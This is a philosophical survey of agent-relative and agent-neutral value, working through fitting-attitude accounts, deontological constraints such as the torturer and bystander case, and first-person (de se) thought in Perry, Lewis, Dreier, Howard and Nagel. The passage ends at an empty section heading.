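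Suppose Cullity is depressed and his daughter's news leaves him unmoved. Her success is no longer good according to him, but it still merits celebration from him, which is why his lack of response is an impairment. This is harder to explain if a person's own attitudes determine what is good relative to them, as Fritzson proposes. A fitting-attitude account also lets us say that a cold father is wrong to be indifferent to Tommy's leg.

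### Where the account came from

In *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, Hurka (2014) describes a forerunner of this account. Sidgwick took "my good" to be what I ought to desire when I consider only my own existence. That restriction suits an egoist, but it leaves out a parent's concern for what happens in a child's life. Cullity credits J. L. A. Garcia (1986) and, later, Portmore (2007) with the more general idea that what merits favour depends on who is doing the favouring. Portmore was replying to an early version of Schroeder's arguments.

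In *Neutral and Relative Value after Moore*, Michael Smith (2003) tried to explain what makes an attitude fitting. He holds a dispositional theory of value, which analyses value in terms of what people would want under ideal conditions. As Hammerton states such a theory, to judge one outcome better than another is to judge that you would prefer it if your preferences were maximally informed, coherent and unified. A father who is indifferent to Tommy because he is ignorant, or because his desires are incoherent, would then be mistaken.

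The theory has more trouble with a father who would stay indifferent however informed and coherent he became. If idealized people can want different things, the theory implies that he is right not to care. Michael Smith can avoid that result if all idealized people would want the same things. Parmigiani (2023) presents the theory this way in *En torno al incierto papel de la relatividad agencial*, where something is valuable so far as any agent with fully informed, coherent and unified desires would want it. Parmigiani questions what role this leaves for relative value. Hammerton points out that if everyone's idealized preferences converge on one ranking of outcomes, that ranking is correct for everybody, even though each person's judgements are about their own idealized preferences.

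The theory can rule out the cold father and keep relative value only if idealized people agree on a pattern of concern, each caring most about their own children. Jones and Smith would then share it but rank the boys' recoveries differently. It isn't obvious that information and coherence alone would produce this pattern in someone who began without it. Michael Smith still held a dispositional theory in a later retrospective on his book *The Moral Problem*. Cullity's version does not depend on a dispositional theory. He finds it plausible that a parent's relationship to a child affects what response news about the child merits from the parent. He therefore has no special difficulty with the cold father, but he says less about why parenthood matters.

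### The torturer and the bystander

In Cullity's example, an agent has decided to torture A to prevent other people from torturing B and C. A bystander could stop him. People who accept a constraint against torture usually think that the agent must not torture A, but that the bystander should not stop him, since that would result in two tortures instead of one.

A consequentialist with a single neutral ranking can say that the agent must not torture A, or that the bystander should not stop him, but not both. To forbid the agent's act, they could say that torturing someone *to prevent two tortures* is more than twice as bad as ordinary torture. This works even if the other torturers have the same excuse, because the consequentialist can count torturing someone to prevent two of these preventive tortures as a further kind of act, again more than twice as bad. But if the outcome in which the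 agent tortures A is worse on everyone's ranking, the bystander ought to stop him. To tell the bystander to stand back, the consequentialist has to rank that outcome as better.

Relative rankings make the verdicts compatible. It is fitting for the agent to prefer the outcome in which he does not torture anyone. The bystander tortures no one in either outcome, so it is fitting for the bystander to prefer the one with fewer tortures.

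A neutral consequentialist might try to do without the second ranking. Kieran Setiya proposes a neutral theory that he says captures constraints. According to Hammerton, Setiya and Dougherty treat a killing meant to save other victims as a different kind of act from, for example, a vengeful one. Hammerton replies with a case in which I can ensure either that I do not kill someone in revenge or that you do not, and neither killing would be meant to prevent anything. The constraint requires me to ensure that I do not kill, but a ranking on which your vengeful killing is as bad as mine cannot explain why. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, also argue that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints.

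The torture case supports relative rankings only for someone who already thinks that right action depends on a ranking of outcomes. Other philosophers can say that the agent must not torture and that the bystander may stand back, while taking no view on what either should prefer. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore tries to persuade these philosophers too. He argues that constraints are more plausible within an act-consequentialist framework than within the standard one, which treats them as side-constraints, or limits on what we may do in pursuit of our ends.

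### Five accounts of neutral value

Defenders of relative value need neutral value as well. Constraints seem paradoxical because Franz must not commit one murder even to prevent two, although two murders are neutrally worse than one. A theory on which nothing is neutrally worse than anything else cannot describe this problem. Cullity considers five ways of explaining neutral value in terms of fitting attitudes and rejects the first four.

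Perhaps some things merit a response without meriting it from anyone in particular. Nelson Mandela's achievement, for example, is praiseworthy whatever the facts about the people who might praise it. Neutral value could then be a kind of fittingness that does not involve a responder. Cullity objects by considering an outcome in which nobody tortures A, B or C. This outcome is neutrally better than the other two outcomes, and an agent who can bring it about surely ought to. But a relative theory bases what he ought to do on the ranking relative to him, and on this proposal "neutrally better" does not imply "better relative to him", so the theory could not imply that he ought to prevent all three tortures.

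This problem disappears if an outcome is neutrally good when it is fitting for everyone to favour it, since everyone includes the agent. But Schroeder shows that this proposal makes constraints impossible. He starts with "better", because something is good when it is better than enough other things, just as someone is tall when taller than enough other people. One outcome is then neutrally better than another if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. Suppose that one murder by Franz is neutrally better than two by Hans and Jens. Then it is fitting for Franz to prefer committing the murder, so this outcome is better relative to him, and he ought to kill. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to give up the fitting-attitude account of relative value or of neutral value, the explanation of constraints by relative value, or the judgement that two murders are neutrally worse than one.

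Michael Smith explains neutral value through the features that make an outcome good. Hammerton reports an example from Smith's later work, in which a falling tree narrowly misses a child. Everyone can be glad that someone escaped serious injury. If the child is mine, I can also be glad that *my* child escaped, and nobody can describe that feature fully without referring to me. On this view, value is neutral when it comes from features we can describe without referring to the person responding, and relative when it comes from features we cannot describe that way. Both can count in one person's ranking. The smaller number of murders counts in favour of Franz killing, but the fact that *he* would be the murderer counts more strongly against it.

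Cullity objects to Michael Smith's account with the example of a race between two equally deserving runners. One might think that a tie would be neutrally best, but only if both runners try their hardest to win, since otherwise they would not deserve the prize. It is then fitting for each runner to prefer winning, so it is not fitting for anyone to prefer the tie. This combination seems coherent, but Cullity thinks Smith's account cannot make sense of it.

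The race clearly defeats the view that neutral value is what it is fitting for everyone to favour, since no runner should prefer the tie. It is less clearly a problem for Michael Smith. A tie would give both runners what they deserve, and we can describe that feature without referring to either runner in particular. Each runner could give it some weight but give more to winning. The tie would then be best in neutral respects without being anyone's first preference overall. To rule out this reply, Cullity would have to say that runners who are properly competing should give the tie no weight at all, which is harder to believe.

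On the present account, something is good relative to *x* if it is fitting for *x* to favour it. It therefore makes no sense to define neutral value as what is good relative to the universe, or relative to nowhere, because the universe does not favour anything. One might draw such a definition from Sidgwick's point of view of the universe, or from Nagel's objective standpoint, from which my own concerns are only one set among others.

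Cullity accepts the remaining proposal, which Suikkanen made in *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-to* (2009) in reply to Schroeder. On this view, an outcome is neutrally good if it is fitting for an impartial spectator to favour it. Suikkanen's spectator is imaginary, has no personal relations to anyone and does not act in any of the outcomes. In his example, Joe can stop Jill from killing two people only by killing her, and it is fitting for the spectator to prefer that he kill her, since fewer people will die. The example is awkward because many people think that one may kill an attacker to save her victims. Franz is a better example because his victim would be innocent.

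Cullity adds that the spectator must be impartial in the right way. A judge who decides a lawsuit by tossing a coin is impartial, and so is a despot who makes people suffer indiscriminately. Proper impartiality can mean considering need, desert or talent when distributing something, or considering only agreed procedures when running an institution. We therefore have to know a good deal about what matters before we can say what it is fitting for the spectator to prefer, so the spectator can help us define neutral value but not discover it.

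The table shows how each person should rank Cullity's three outcomes if the spectator should prefer fewer tortures, whoever commits them.

| Outcome | Agent | Bystander | Impartial spectator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tortures anyone | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| The agent does not torture A; others torture B and C | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| The agent tortures A; nobody tortures B or C | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |

The outcome without torture ranks first for the agent as well as for the spectator, because nothing about the agent explains why he should respond to it differently. His ranking differs from the spectator's only where his own involvement or a personal relationship makes a different response fitting.

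A referee of Suikkanen's paper objected that Joe then cannot really care which outcome is neutrally better, since he does not share the spectator's preferences. Suikkanen replies that Joe should care about this to a high but limited degree. He can first work out which outcome is neutrally best, then consider whether his relationships or his own part in events make another outcome better relative to him. If they don't, he should bring about the neutrally best outcome.

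### Regan's question again

Regan asked why Jones should act on the ranking of Tommy's father when other rankings have equal credentials. If rankings consist of fitting preferences, Jones can answer that Smith's ranking is about what it is fitting for Smith to prefer. Jones can know that it is fitting for Smith to be proud of having run a marathon, but that gives Jones no reason to be proud of it himself. Likewise, he can know that it is fitting for Smith to prefer John's recovery without having any reason to share the preference.

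In Regan's terms, Jones evaluatively occupies a position if he must give it special prominence in his role as an evaluator. Regan was thinking of an evaluator as someone who makes judgements, and Jones can make correct judgements about anybody's ranking. But people also evaluate outcomes by hoping for them, preferring them or grieving over them. Whether Jones's preference is fitting depends on what the outcomes merit from *him*. He can't choose to have it assessed by Smith's standard, just as he can't choose whose evidence makes his beliefs reasonable. To this extent, Jones does evaluatively occupy his own position.

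Regan said that a neutral theory explains right action more completely because it leaves no question of which ranking to act on. Suikkanen's proposal raises that question for neutral theories too because, as he acknowledges, it reduces neutral goodness to what is good relative to an impartial spectator. The neutral ranking is then one more relative ranking, and Jones is not in the spectator's position, so a neutral consequentialist has to explain why Jones should act on what it is fitting for someone else to prefer. Cullity thinks that traditional consequentialists answered by identifying the moral point of view with the impartial one. He thinks this was a mistake because morality only sometimes requires impartiality. Regan could avoid the question by following Moore and holding that goodness does not consist in meriting anyone's attitudes.

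The answer to Regan has a drawback, because it makes the tie between Jones and his ranking part of the definition of relative goodness. Regan had distinguished between the claim that Tommy's broken leg is worse from Jones's point of view and the claim that Jones ought to care more about it, but the fitting-attitude account treats these as the same claim. If being worse relative to Jones just *is* meriting more concern from Jones, then the fact that the broken leg is worse relative to him cannot explain why he should be more concerned about it.

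Defenders of relative value therefore face a dilemma. If whether an outcome is good relative to Jones is separate from how he should respond to it, they need a further principle to explain why he should pursue it. If it is only a matter of how he should respond, they need no such principle, but calling an outcome good relative to Jones may then mean only that he is required to pursue it. That was Regan's second reading of Sen, on which "good" is too empty a notion to explain why any act is right.

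Cullity's argument from preference to action shows how close the account comes to the second reading. Suppose I know that the outcome of doing something, including my doing it, is preferable to every outcome in which I don't. Then it seems the act must be at least as worthy of choice as any alternative, and so permissible. Cullity uses this argument to support a relative version of the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. But the argument moves so directly from preference to choice that a critic may suspect there is no real difference between them. Saying that it is not fitting for Franz to prefer committing a murder would then be another way of saying that he must not commit it.

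### Grief and celebration

The best reply is that attitudes can be fitting even when nobody has to choose. The two parents aren't deciding anything when they hear their children's news. Hammerton compares an outcome in which my mother drowns with one in which an equally worthy stranger drowns. I ought to rank my mother's drowning as worse, and someone who knows neither of them ought to rank the two as equally bad, although neither of us acts in either outcome. These judgements are therefore free-standing, as Regan required.

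The fitting-attitude account also limits what can count as good relative to someone. On Regan's second reading, red doors would be good relative to Jones if a theory told him to promote them. On the fitting-attitude account, they would be good relative to him only if it were fitting for him to be glad of them. Jones's duty to help Tommy is different, because we can see why Tommy's recovery merits a father's gladness before we ask what the father ought to do. In cases of parental concern, relative goodness therefore helps explain what the parent ought to do.

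It is harder to find the same independent support for constraints. Suppose Franz wakes up with no memory of the past week and learns that either he murdered one innocent person or Hans and Jens murdered one each. He has nothing to decide. But if a murder he commits is worse relative to him than two by other people, and "worse" is a matter of fitting preference, he should hope that two people were murdered instead of one. It is doubtful that this hope is fitting, though it would be understandable, since nobody wants to discover that he is a murderer. Franz might well be ashamed of hoping that an extra person had died so that he himself would be innocent.

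The fact that remorse is fitting only for the murderer does not help either, since Franz can feel remorse without thinking that two murders by others would have been preferable.

Those who make value relative to times could also reply that a murder is especially bad relative to Franz only at the time he commits it. It may then be fitting for Franz to hope, a week afterwards, that only one person died. This reply avoids the counterexample. But if the special ranking holds only while Franz is deciding whether to kill, we cannot use his hopes or regrets at other times as evidence for it, and Regan can say that the ranking merely restates the constraint.

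Schroeder raises a related doubt about using fitting attitudes to explain constraints. Suppose outcome A is better than outcome B, and Franz can stop Hans and Jens from preferring B only by preferring B himself. It is still not fitting for him to prefer B, even though his doing so would mean one unfitting preference instead of two. So there are constraints on attitudes too, and nobody thinks we need relative value to explain them. Schroeder asks why we should need it to explain constraints on acts.

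A consequentialist can answer that preferences differ from acts. Whether a preference is fitting depends on its object, not on the effects of having it, as the example of the billionaire and the toxin shows. Acts are ways of bringing things about, so it is puzzling if someone must not bring about the best outcome. But this answer will persuade only those who already think that we should judge acts by what they bring about. Other philosophers can say that murder is wrong because of what it is, just as a preference for B is unfitting because of what B is.

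Even in Jones's case, someone might accept the explanation based on fitting attitudes but doubt that it needs a ranking of outcomes. Jones loves Tommy, not the state of affairs in which Tommy recovers. Elizabeth Anderson, whose theory Cullity contrasts with relative consequentialism, holds that acts are right if they express a rational attitude to what has value, which includes things other than outcomes. On a theory like hers, Jones should help Tommy because that is how a father properly expresses his love, and the ranking only reflects that conclusion. Cullity accepts that outcomes need not be the only things with value, but a consequentialist still has to make right action depend on how outcomes rank.

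### Whether partial concern is an illusion

All of these arguments assume that it can be fitting for Jones to care more about Tommy than about John. Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, suggests a reason to doubt this. He is sympathetic to the old thesis that we desire things "under the guise of the good" (roughly, that to desire something is to see it as good). Partial attitudes, such as people's special concern for themselves, are a problem for this thesis because they do not correspond to what is absolutely good. After criticizing three other solutions, Hazlett proposes that partial attitudes are a kind of illusion.

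On this proposal, Tommy's recovery seems better to Jones than John's, although it is not. The illusion need not be Jones's fault. A stick half in water looks bent even to people with perfect eyesight who know it is straight, and Jones might likewise be unable to stop seeing his son's injury as the worse one. Sen had allowed that everyone in a certain position could share the same illusion, so the fact that any father would see the injury this way does not show that fathers are right.

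If this is correct, relative rankings describe only how outcomes appear from different positions, and they no longer give people reasons to act. Someone who knows the stick only looks bent does not act as if it were bent. Jones would need another justification for helping Tommy first, such as the neutral reason that children do better when parents look after their own. That reason would not justify Kimbo in saving his daughter when he could save two other children instead.

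The illusion view has an implausible consequence for the depressed parent, whose illness leaves them no more pleased by their daughter's success than by a stranger's. If special concern for one's child is an illusion, this parent has in one respect come to see things more accurately. Most people would say the parent is missing something. Hazlett could reply that some illusions are good for people and that losing them can be a symptom of illness. But this does not quite capture the thought that the daughter's news *merits* a response her parent is failing to give.

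A defender of relative value can also deny that Jones is under an illusion by saying that his concern presents Tommy's recovery as better *relative to him*, which it is. But a worried father like Jones seems to experience the injury as simply terrible, not as terrible relative to himself. Cullity's comparison with a card game suggests an answer. One player says that the draw pile is on the left, and the player opposite says it is on the right. Neither is likely to be thinking about where they are sitting, but what each says is true relative to their own seat, and neither is under an illusion.

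## First-person thought and the idea of a privileged standpoint

Jones, worried about his son Tommy, thinks, "My son is hurt." Philosophers call first-person thoughts like this *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". Regan paraphrases the thought as a judgement from the point of view of someone who happens to be Tommy's father, and Smith can make that judgement too. The paraphrase leaves out "my". If that word carries evaluative content, Jones's evaluations are tied to his own position, which he occupies evaluatively as well as empirically.

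### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went around the counter. Finally he realized that he was the shopper he was chasing. He stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

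Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have stopped him unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses the word "I". Indexicals are words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry calls them essential in such cases because we cannot explain the action without them.

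A belief about the right person is not enough either. Suppose there are mirrors at both ends of the aisle, and Perry mistakes his own reflection for another shopper. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess." His belief is about himself, but it makes him speed up.

Jones could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose he wakes up in hospital with no memory of who he is, and a nurse mentions that a boy called Tommy has broken his leg. Jones may work out that this is especially bad relative to Tommy's father and still feel only a stranger's sympathy. He gets out of bed when he realizes "That's my son". So Regan's paraphrase omits something that affects what Jones does.

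One might try to supply it by making truth relative to persons, as Sen makes goodness relative to positions. "I am making a mess" would then be true for Perry and false for careful shoppers. Perry replies that other shoppers can also believe that it is true for Perry, and this gives them no reason to look in their carts. It is also not enough that Perry is the person for whom he believes it true, because he could believe it true for the man in the mirror, not realize that he is that man, and keep walking.

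Regan finds a similar gap between the fact that Jones is Tommy's father and the judgements relative to Jones's position as his father. In Perry's case something does fill the gap, because shoppers who realize they are the ones making the mess stop. A defender of relative value can hope the same thing fills the gap for Jones.

Perry explains first-person belief by distinguishing what people believe from the state of mind in which they believe it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state of mind that people express by saying "I am making a mess". But only Perry can believe this about Perry by being in that state, and the state explains why he stops. He prefers this solution to positing propositions that only one person can grasp, because he believes in one common world rather than many private perspectives.

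If this is right, Jones and Smith can agree completely about how bad the injury is relative to each of them and still be in different states of mind. That difference would explain why only Jones rushes to the ward. But their judgements about what is good or bad would not differ, so Regan could still say that the content of Jones's evaluations favours no position.

### Jones's ranking in two forms

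Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, makes the first-person element part of a belief's content. He holds that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. In the supermarket, Perry ascribes to himself the property of making a mess. One can express the same idea with centred worlds, which are possible worlds each with one inhabitant marked. An ordinary belief rules out some ways the world might be, while a first-person belief also rules out some of the people one might be within it.

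Lewis supports this with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, though there was no further fact about the world for him to learn. Lewis argues that desire works the same way. If both gods want their world to be exactly as it is and neither cares which god he is, one of them could begin to want also to be the god on the tallest mountain, without wanting the world to be any different.

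According to Lewis, decision theory hardly has to change to accommodate this. One assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. This gives two ways to write Jones's ranking. Let *a* be Jones and *b* be Smith, let *T* be the world in which Tommy gets the help, and let *J* be the world in which John does. With the same illustrative scores as before, the two forms are:

| World | A separate function for each father | One function for centred worlds |
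|---|---|---|
| Tommy gets the help | *V*ₐ(*T*) = 3; *V*ᵦ(*T*) = 1 | *U*(*T*, *a*) = 3; *U*(*T*, *b*) = 1 |
| John gets the help | *V*ₐ(*J*) = 1; *V*ᵦ(*J*) = 3 | *U*(*J*, *a*) = 1; *U*(*J*, *b*) = 3 |

The numbers are the same, but the fathers now share one function, *U*, which gives a higher score when the marked person's own child gets the help. This might seem to remove Regan's question, because Jones no longer has several rankings to choose from.

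But we can still ask why Jones should consider only the score with himself marked. If he helps Tommy, the resulting world contains Smith as well as himself, and *U* scores that world at 3 with Jones marked and 1 with Smith marked. If he added the scores for both fathers, each world would get 4, and he would have no reason to prefer either.

The same procedure gives a worse result for Franz. Suppose again that a murder scores −3 when the marked person commits it and −1 when anyone else does. If Franz murders to prevent Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, the scores with Franz, Hans and Jens marked are −3, −1 and −1, for a total of −5. If he refrains, they are −2, −4 and −4, for a total of −10, so the procedure implies that he ought to kill. The constraint holds only if Franz ignores the scores with other people marked.

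Lewis can explain why people do something like this when they consider what they *want*. In an example he takes from Perry, an amnesiac called Lingens is lost in a library. Lewis supposes that Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. The one at Stanford must go down to get out, and the one in the Widener library must go up. In a world where both go down, only the Stanford man escapes. Lingens wants to be the man who escapes in that world, rather than simply liking or disliking the world as a whole. Lewis explains how a person can have a self-centred desire, but he does not try to show that such desires are correct or that their objects are good.

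### Accepting a norm by preferring a property

In 1996 James Dreier used Lewis's idea to explain how someone can accept a norm that gives different people different aims. He was trying to solve a problem for noncognitivists, who think that normative judgements consist at least partly in attitudes such as preferences. *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms* (Ayars and Rosen, 2021) traces the problem to an argument Brian Medlin published in 1957. Suppose Tom and Harry are running a race that each would benefit from winning. An egoist judges that Tom should win and that Harry should win. If judging that someone should win means preferring that he win, the egoist prefers Tom's victory to Harry's and Harry's to Tom's, which is incoherent.

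Dreier's solution is that the egoist prefers a *property*, meaning that he prefers to have it himself. He accepts that everyone should benefit themselves by preferring to be someone who benefits himself. He judges that Harry should win by having this preference and believing that Harry can have that property only by winning. He can therefore approve of Harry's trying to win without wanting Harry to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that an egoist prefers that Smith do well if he himself is Smith, and that Jones do well if he himself is Jones.

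The two fathers could accept a norm of parental care in the same way, each preferring to be someone who helps his own child first. Jones can then approve of Smith helping John while still wishing that Tommy had got the help. Dreier wrote that a single ranking of states of affairs cannot represent a theory of this kind, but a single ranking of properties can.

On this account, Jones's evaluations are closely tied to him because evaluating consists in preferring a property for himself. He can imagine being Smith, but he cannot prefer things for himself in Smith's place. But Regan would notice that Jones does not have this preference *because* the property is good. Jones's judgement that he ought to help Tommy partly consists in the preference, so the goodness of the outcome explains neither.

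Ayars and Rosen object that Dreier cannot make sense of what they call the solitary shark, a person who judges that he ought to look after his own interests but has no opinion on how others should act. He may be too cautious to generalize, or may never have considered the question. Because he shares the egoist's preference, Dreier's account implies that he accepts egoism as a norm for everyone. A father could similarly be devoted to his own son and have no opinion about other fathers. His devotion would be as first-personal as Jones's, but it would not be a judgement about what fathers ought to do.

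Another of their objections concerns the egomaniac, who thinks that everyone should benefit *him*. Dreier says that an egomaniac called Alan prefers that Alan win. But if Alan loses his memory, he can still be an egomaniac without caring about anyone called Alan. We might say instead that he prefers to be someone whom everyone benefits. But on Dreier's account he would then also judge that Josie should get everyone to benefit Josie, which an egomaniac does not think. Preferring a property therefore yields norms that centre on whoever is following them, but not norms that centre on the same person for everyone.

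Allan Gibbard's account, which uses plans instead of preferences, faces similar objections. For Gibbard, to judge that Smith should help John is to plan to help John if one is in Smith's situation. Suppose a blow to the head makes the shark lose his memory. For all he knows, he could be anyone, so he plans to benefit Harry if he is Harry and Anastasia if he is Anastasia. Gibbard's account implies that losing his memory has given him opinions about what Harry and Anastasia should do.

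### A killing presented as one's own

In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Nathan Howard argues that thinking of a killing as one's own makes the outcome worse in the ordinary, agent-neutral sense. If he is right, consequentialists can accept constraints without appealing to agent-relative value.

Howard starts from subjective consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends on the outcomes the agent expects rather than those that follow. On this view, the same event can be two different outcomes. In one example, aliens are about to destroy the world, and Lois Lane's phone has enough battery for one call. She knows Clark Kent as a mild colleague and Superman as a hero, and does not realize that they are the same man. If Superman's arrival is worth 10 and Clark's is worth 1, and she has a 99% chance of getting the one she calls and a 1% chance of getting the other,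 then calling Superman has an expected value of 9.91 and calling Clark 1.09. She should therefore call Superman, even though the same man will come either way.

Howard then applies this to the difference between "I" and "Franz". He assumes that some outcomes involve first-person thoughts and that such thoughts are private, so only Franz can think of a killing by Franz as "I kill". Other people can think of it only as "Franz kills". When each of the three men can prevent the other two from killing by killing someone himself, they have these options:

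| Agent | If he kills | If he refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Franz | "I kill", as thought by Franz | Hans and Jens kill |
| Hans | "I kill", as thought by Hans | Franz and Jens kill |
| Jens | "I kill", as thought by Jens | Franz and Hans kill |

A single neutral ranking can now forbid all three men to kill if it ranks the outcomes in the middle column below those on the right. The earlier contradiction does not arise, because Hans cannot choose or avoid Franz's terrible outcome. Howard adds a bystander, Klaus, for whom one killing by somebody else is better than two. So "Franz kills" is better than "I kill" when Franz is the one thinking it, although both describe the same event.

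Howard holds that value here belongs to the outcome as the agent represents it, in reply to the possible objection that two outcomes cannot differ in value if the events are identical. Two representations of the same killing can differ in value, just as two paintings of the same landscape can differ in beauty.

If Howard is right, Regan cannot ask which ranking Franz should act on, because there is only one. But Lois's case supports Howard less than it seems to, because the way she thinks of the man matters only while she doesn't know that Clark is Superman. Once she learned this, the two calls would have the same value for her. Franz already knows that he is Franz and that "Franz kills" and "I kill" describe the same killing, so ignorance cannot explain why one of these outcomes should be worse than the other.

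Privacy raises another difficulty. Howard points out that you cannot have my experience of happiness, but a utilitarian would still say that its value bears on what you should do. By the same reasoning, the badness of Franz's private outcome should bear on what Hans should do. Hans cannot think Franz's thought, but he can identify the outcome as the one that Franz would think of as "I kill". If Hans ought to prevent such outcomes, he ought to kill once to stop Franz and Jens from each killing someone, and there is no longer a constraint against doing so.

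Howard answers that only Franz can act on the badness of that outcome. This limits each agent to outcomes as they appear from his own standpoint, much as the relative theory limits him to his own ranking. But Howard has an independent reason for the limit, since subjective consequentialists judge every act by what its agent expects. He also prefers private thoughts to centred worlds for this purpose, because if the worst outcomes were just worlds with someone marked, anyone might have to kill to prevent them.

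Howard assumes the constraint and works out what value would have to be like if neutral consequentialism were also true. He does not claim to derive the constraint from a plausible view about value. People who are confident of both the constraint and neutral consequentialism may accept the result as a discovery, however odd it seems. But the wrongness of killing then explains why killing someone oneself is especially bad, and Regan asked for an explanation in the other direction.

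Howard defends his view by observing that theories based on rules or reasons need the first person too. "It is always wrong to kill" has to mean that it is wrong for *you yourself* to kill. If it meant that it is wrong for anyone to kill, it would give no guidance when somebody will kill whatever you do. A rule against killing by Franz would not be enough even for Franz, because if he forgot his name, he might think he could kill to stop Franz from killing. Howard concludes that if first-person value is puzzling, so are constraints in general. But the examples also suggest that a constraint can depend on "I" without any special kind of value.

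### Whether "I" changes the value or the motive

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that first-person thought raises a special problem. They want to show that "the entire topic is an illusion" (quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*). On this view, Perry's shopper simply thinks of one person in two ways without realizing it. Similarly, someone who wants to thank Superman may walk past Clark Kent, but nobody concludes from this that "Superman" is an essential name. Jones, in his hospital bed, would merely lack ordinary knowledge about who is who.

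Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979. The Superman comparison leaves out part of his example. The person who walks past Clark needs to learn that Clark is Superman, an identity that does not involve the person learning it. But whatever the shopper learns about the man with the torn sack, he also has to think "I am that man" before he will look in his own cart.

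Regan's argument is safe if the sceptics are right, because adding "I" to Jones's judgement would contribute nothing distinctive. If Perry is right, "I" helps explain why Jones acts, but it may still affect only his motive and not what he values.

Suppose Jones still has no memory but learns that he is the father of one of two injured boys. He may already care more about "my son", whichever boy that is. He does not yet care more about Tommy, or about "the son of Tommy's father". When a nurse tells him who he is, he directs his concern towards Tommy. Similarly, Lingens wanted to get out all along, and he takes the right staircase when he learns which library he is in. The first-person element was part of what Jones cared about before it affected what he did. Regan's paraphrase does not capture this concern, so "I" can affect more than motive.

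But thinking in the first person does not determine what Jones should care about. Someone who cares most about "the child next door to me" has an equally first-personal concern, though it seems misplaced. A utilitarian who decides "I must help whichever boy needs it more" also thinks in the first person, as does someone who thinks "My pain matters less than other people's". Jones differs from them because he gives special weight to being a boy's father. "I" marks the person from whom we trace relations such as fatherhood, but it does not determine which relations matter or how much. Jones needs some other reason to think his concern is correct, perhaps that Tommy's injury merits this concern from him.

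### Nagel's charge of solipsism

Thomas Nagel went further and argued that "I" must not make any ultimate difference to a person's reasons. In a chapter of *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel connects the opposite view with solipsism, which in its usual form is the belief that one's own mind is the only one. According to Korsgaard, the central idea is that each of us is one person among others who are equally real. One can set out the argument like this:

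1. If I regard myself as one person among others, I must be able to describe my situation impersonally and omit nothing except which person I am.
2. When I judge that I have a reason to do something, I accept a justification for doing it or for wanting it done, and this can motivate me.
3. I must therefore be able to make the same judgement impersonally, about a person who is in fact me, and accept the same justification.
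4. If the reason is only relative, the impersonal judgement does not justify my wanting anything, because the reason belongs only to the person in question.
5. So if I accept purely relative reasons, I judge myself in a way in which I cannot judge a person whom I regard simply as one among many.

Nagel calls this condition practical solipsism. A practical solipsist may sincerely believe that other people have minds, but in his practical judgements he treats himself as different in kind from everyone else. Nagel concluded that we can avoid this only if all reasons are neutral ("objective", in his terms at the time) and none are purely relative ("subjective"). Jones could then have reason to want Tommy to recover only if everyone else had reason to want it too. Korsgaard points out that this implies that what is good *for* someone must also be good absolutely, which is similar to Moore's conclusion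 about "my own good".

Nicholas Sturgeon criticized Nagel's argument in a 1974 article. *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (William Thomas, 2026) says that Nagel had relied on claims about how far one can express a judgement about reasons both personally and impersonally. Thomas thinks Sturgeon showed that these claims were too fragile to prove Nagel's conclusion, and he says Nagel abandoned the argument. In a postscript to the 1978 edition, Nagel wrote that the argument established only that every subjective reason has an objective counterpart. He allowed that the subjective reason might keep some force of its own.

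The third step is especially open to doubt. Perry, while chasing the sugar trail, could judge impersonally that the shopper with the torn sack ought to straighten it. He did not straighten his own sack, because he had not realized that he was that shopper. He was not denying the reality of other shoppers. An impersonal judgement can therefore lack some of the motivational force of its first-person counterpart without solipsism being the cause.

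Nagel could reply that Perry *wanted* somebody to straighten the sack, even when he thought it was another man's, and that a practical solipsist would lack even this impersonal desire. But Perry wanted this because a mess in a supermarket gives anyone a reason to want it cleaned up. Nagel has to show that every reason is like this, which defenders of agent-relative reasons deny. Jones can judge, in exactly the same sense, that he has reason to favour Tommy and that Smith has reason to favour John. He regards both fathers as equally real and their reasons as equally genuine, but it does not follow that he must want what Smith has reason to want.

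*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out that Nagel has to show that practical solipsism is a real condition, not just a way of speaking that people could avoid by rewording their principles. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* (2005), argues that any argument of this kind must fail.

William Thomas tries to revive the argument with a thought experiment. An omniscient observer who is nobody in particular controls what everyone does. The observer knows every detail of the experiences of two people, A and B, including that each has a sense of being himself, and has no reason to favour either. It then jumps into one of their minds at random and finds that it is A. Thomas argues that "I am A" is not new information, because the observer already knew that A experiences being A, so this knowledge cannot provide a new reason to favour A's interests. He concludes that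 favouring one's own interests because they are one's own conflicts with accepting that other people's experiences are equally real.

Lewis's two gods suggest otherwise, since each knows every fact about the world but not which god he is. But even if Thomas is right that the observer learns nothing, a reason need not come from new information. Jones has a reason to favour Tommy, if he has one, because he is Tommy's father. The observer knew from the start that Jones was Tommy's father, and could also have known that this gave Jones a reason. The observer had no such reason because it was not anybody's father. If it became Jones, it would be Tommy's father and would have whatever reason Jones has, whether or not it learned anything.

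### Presence and standpoints

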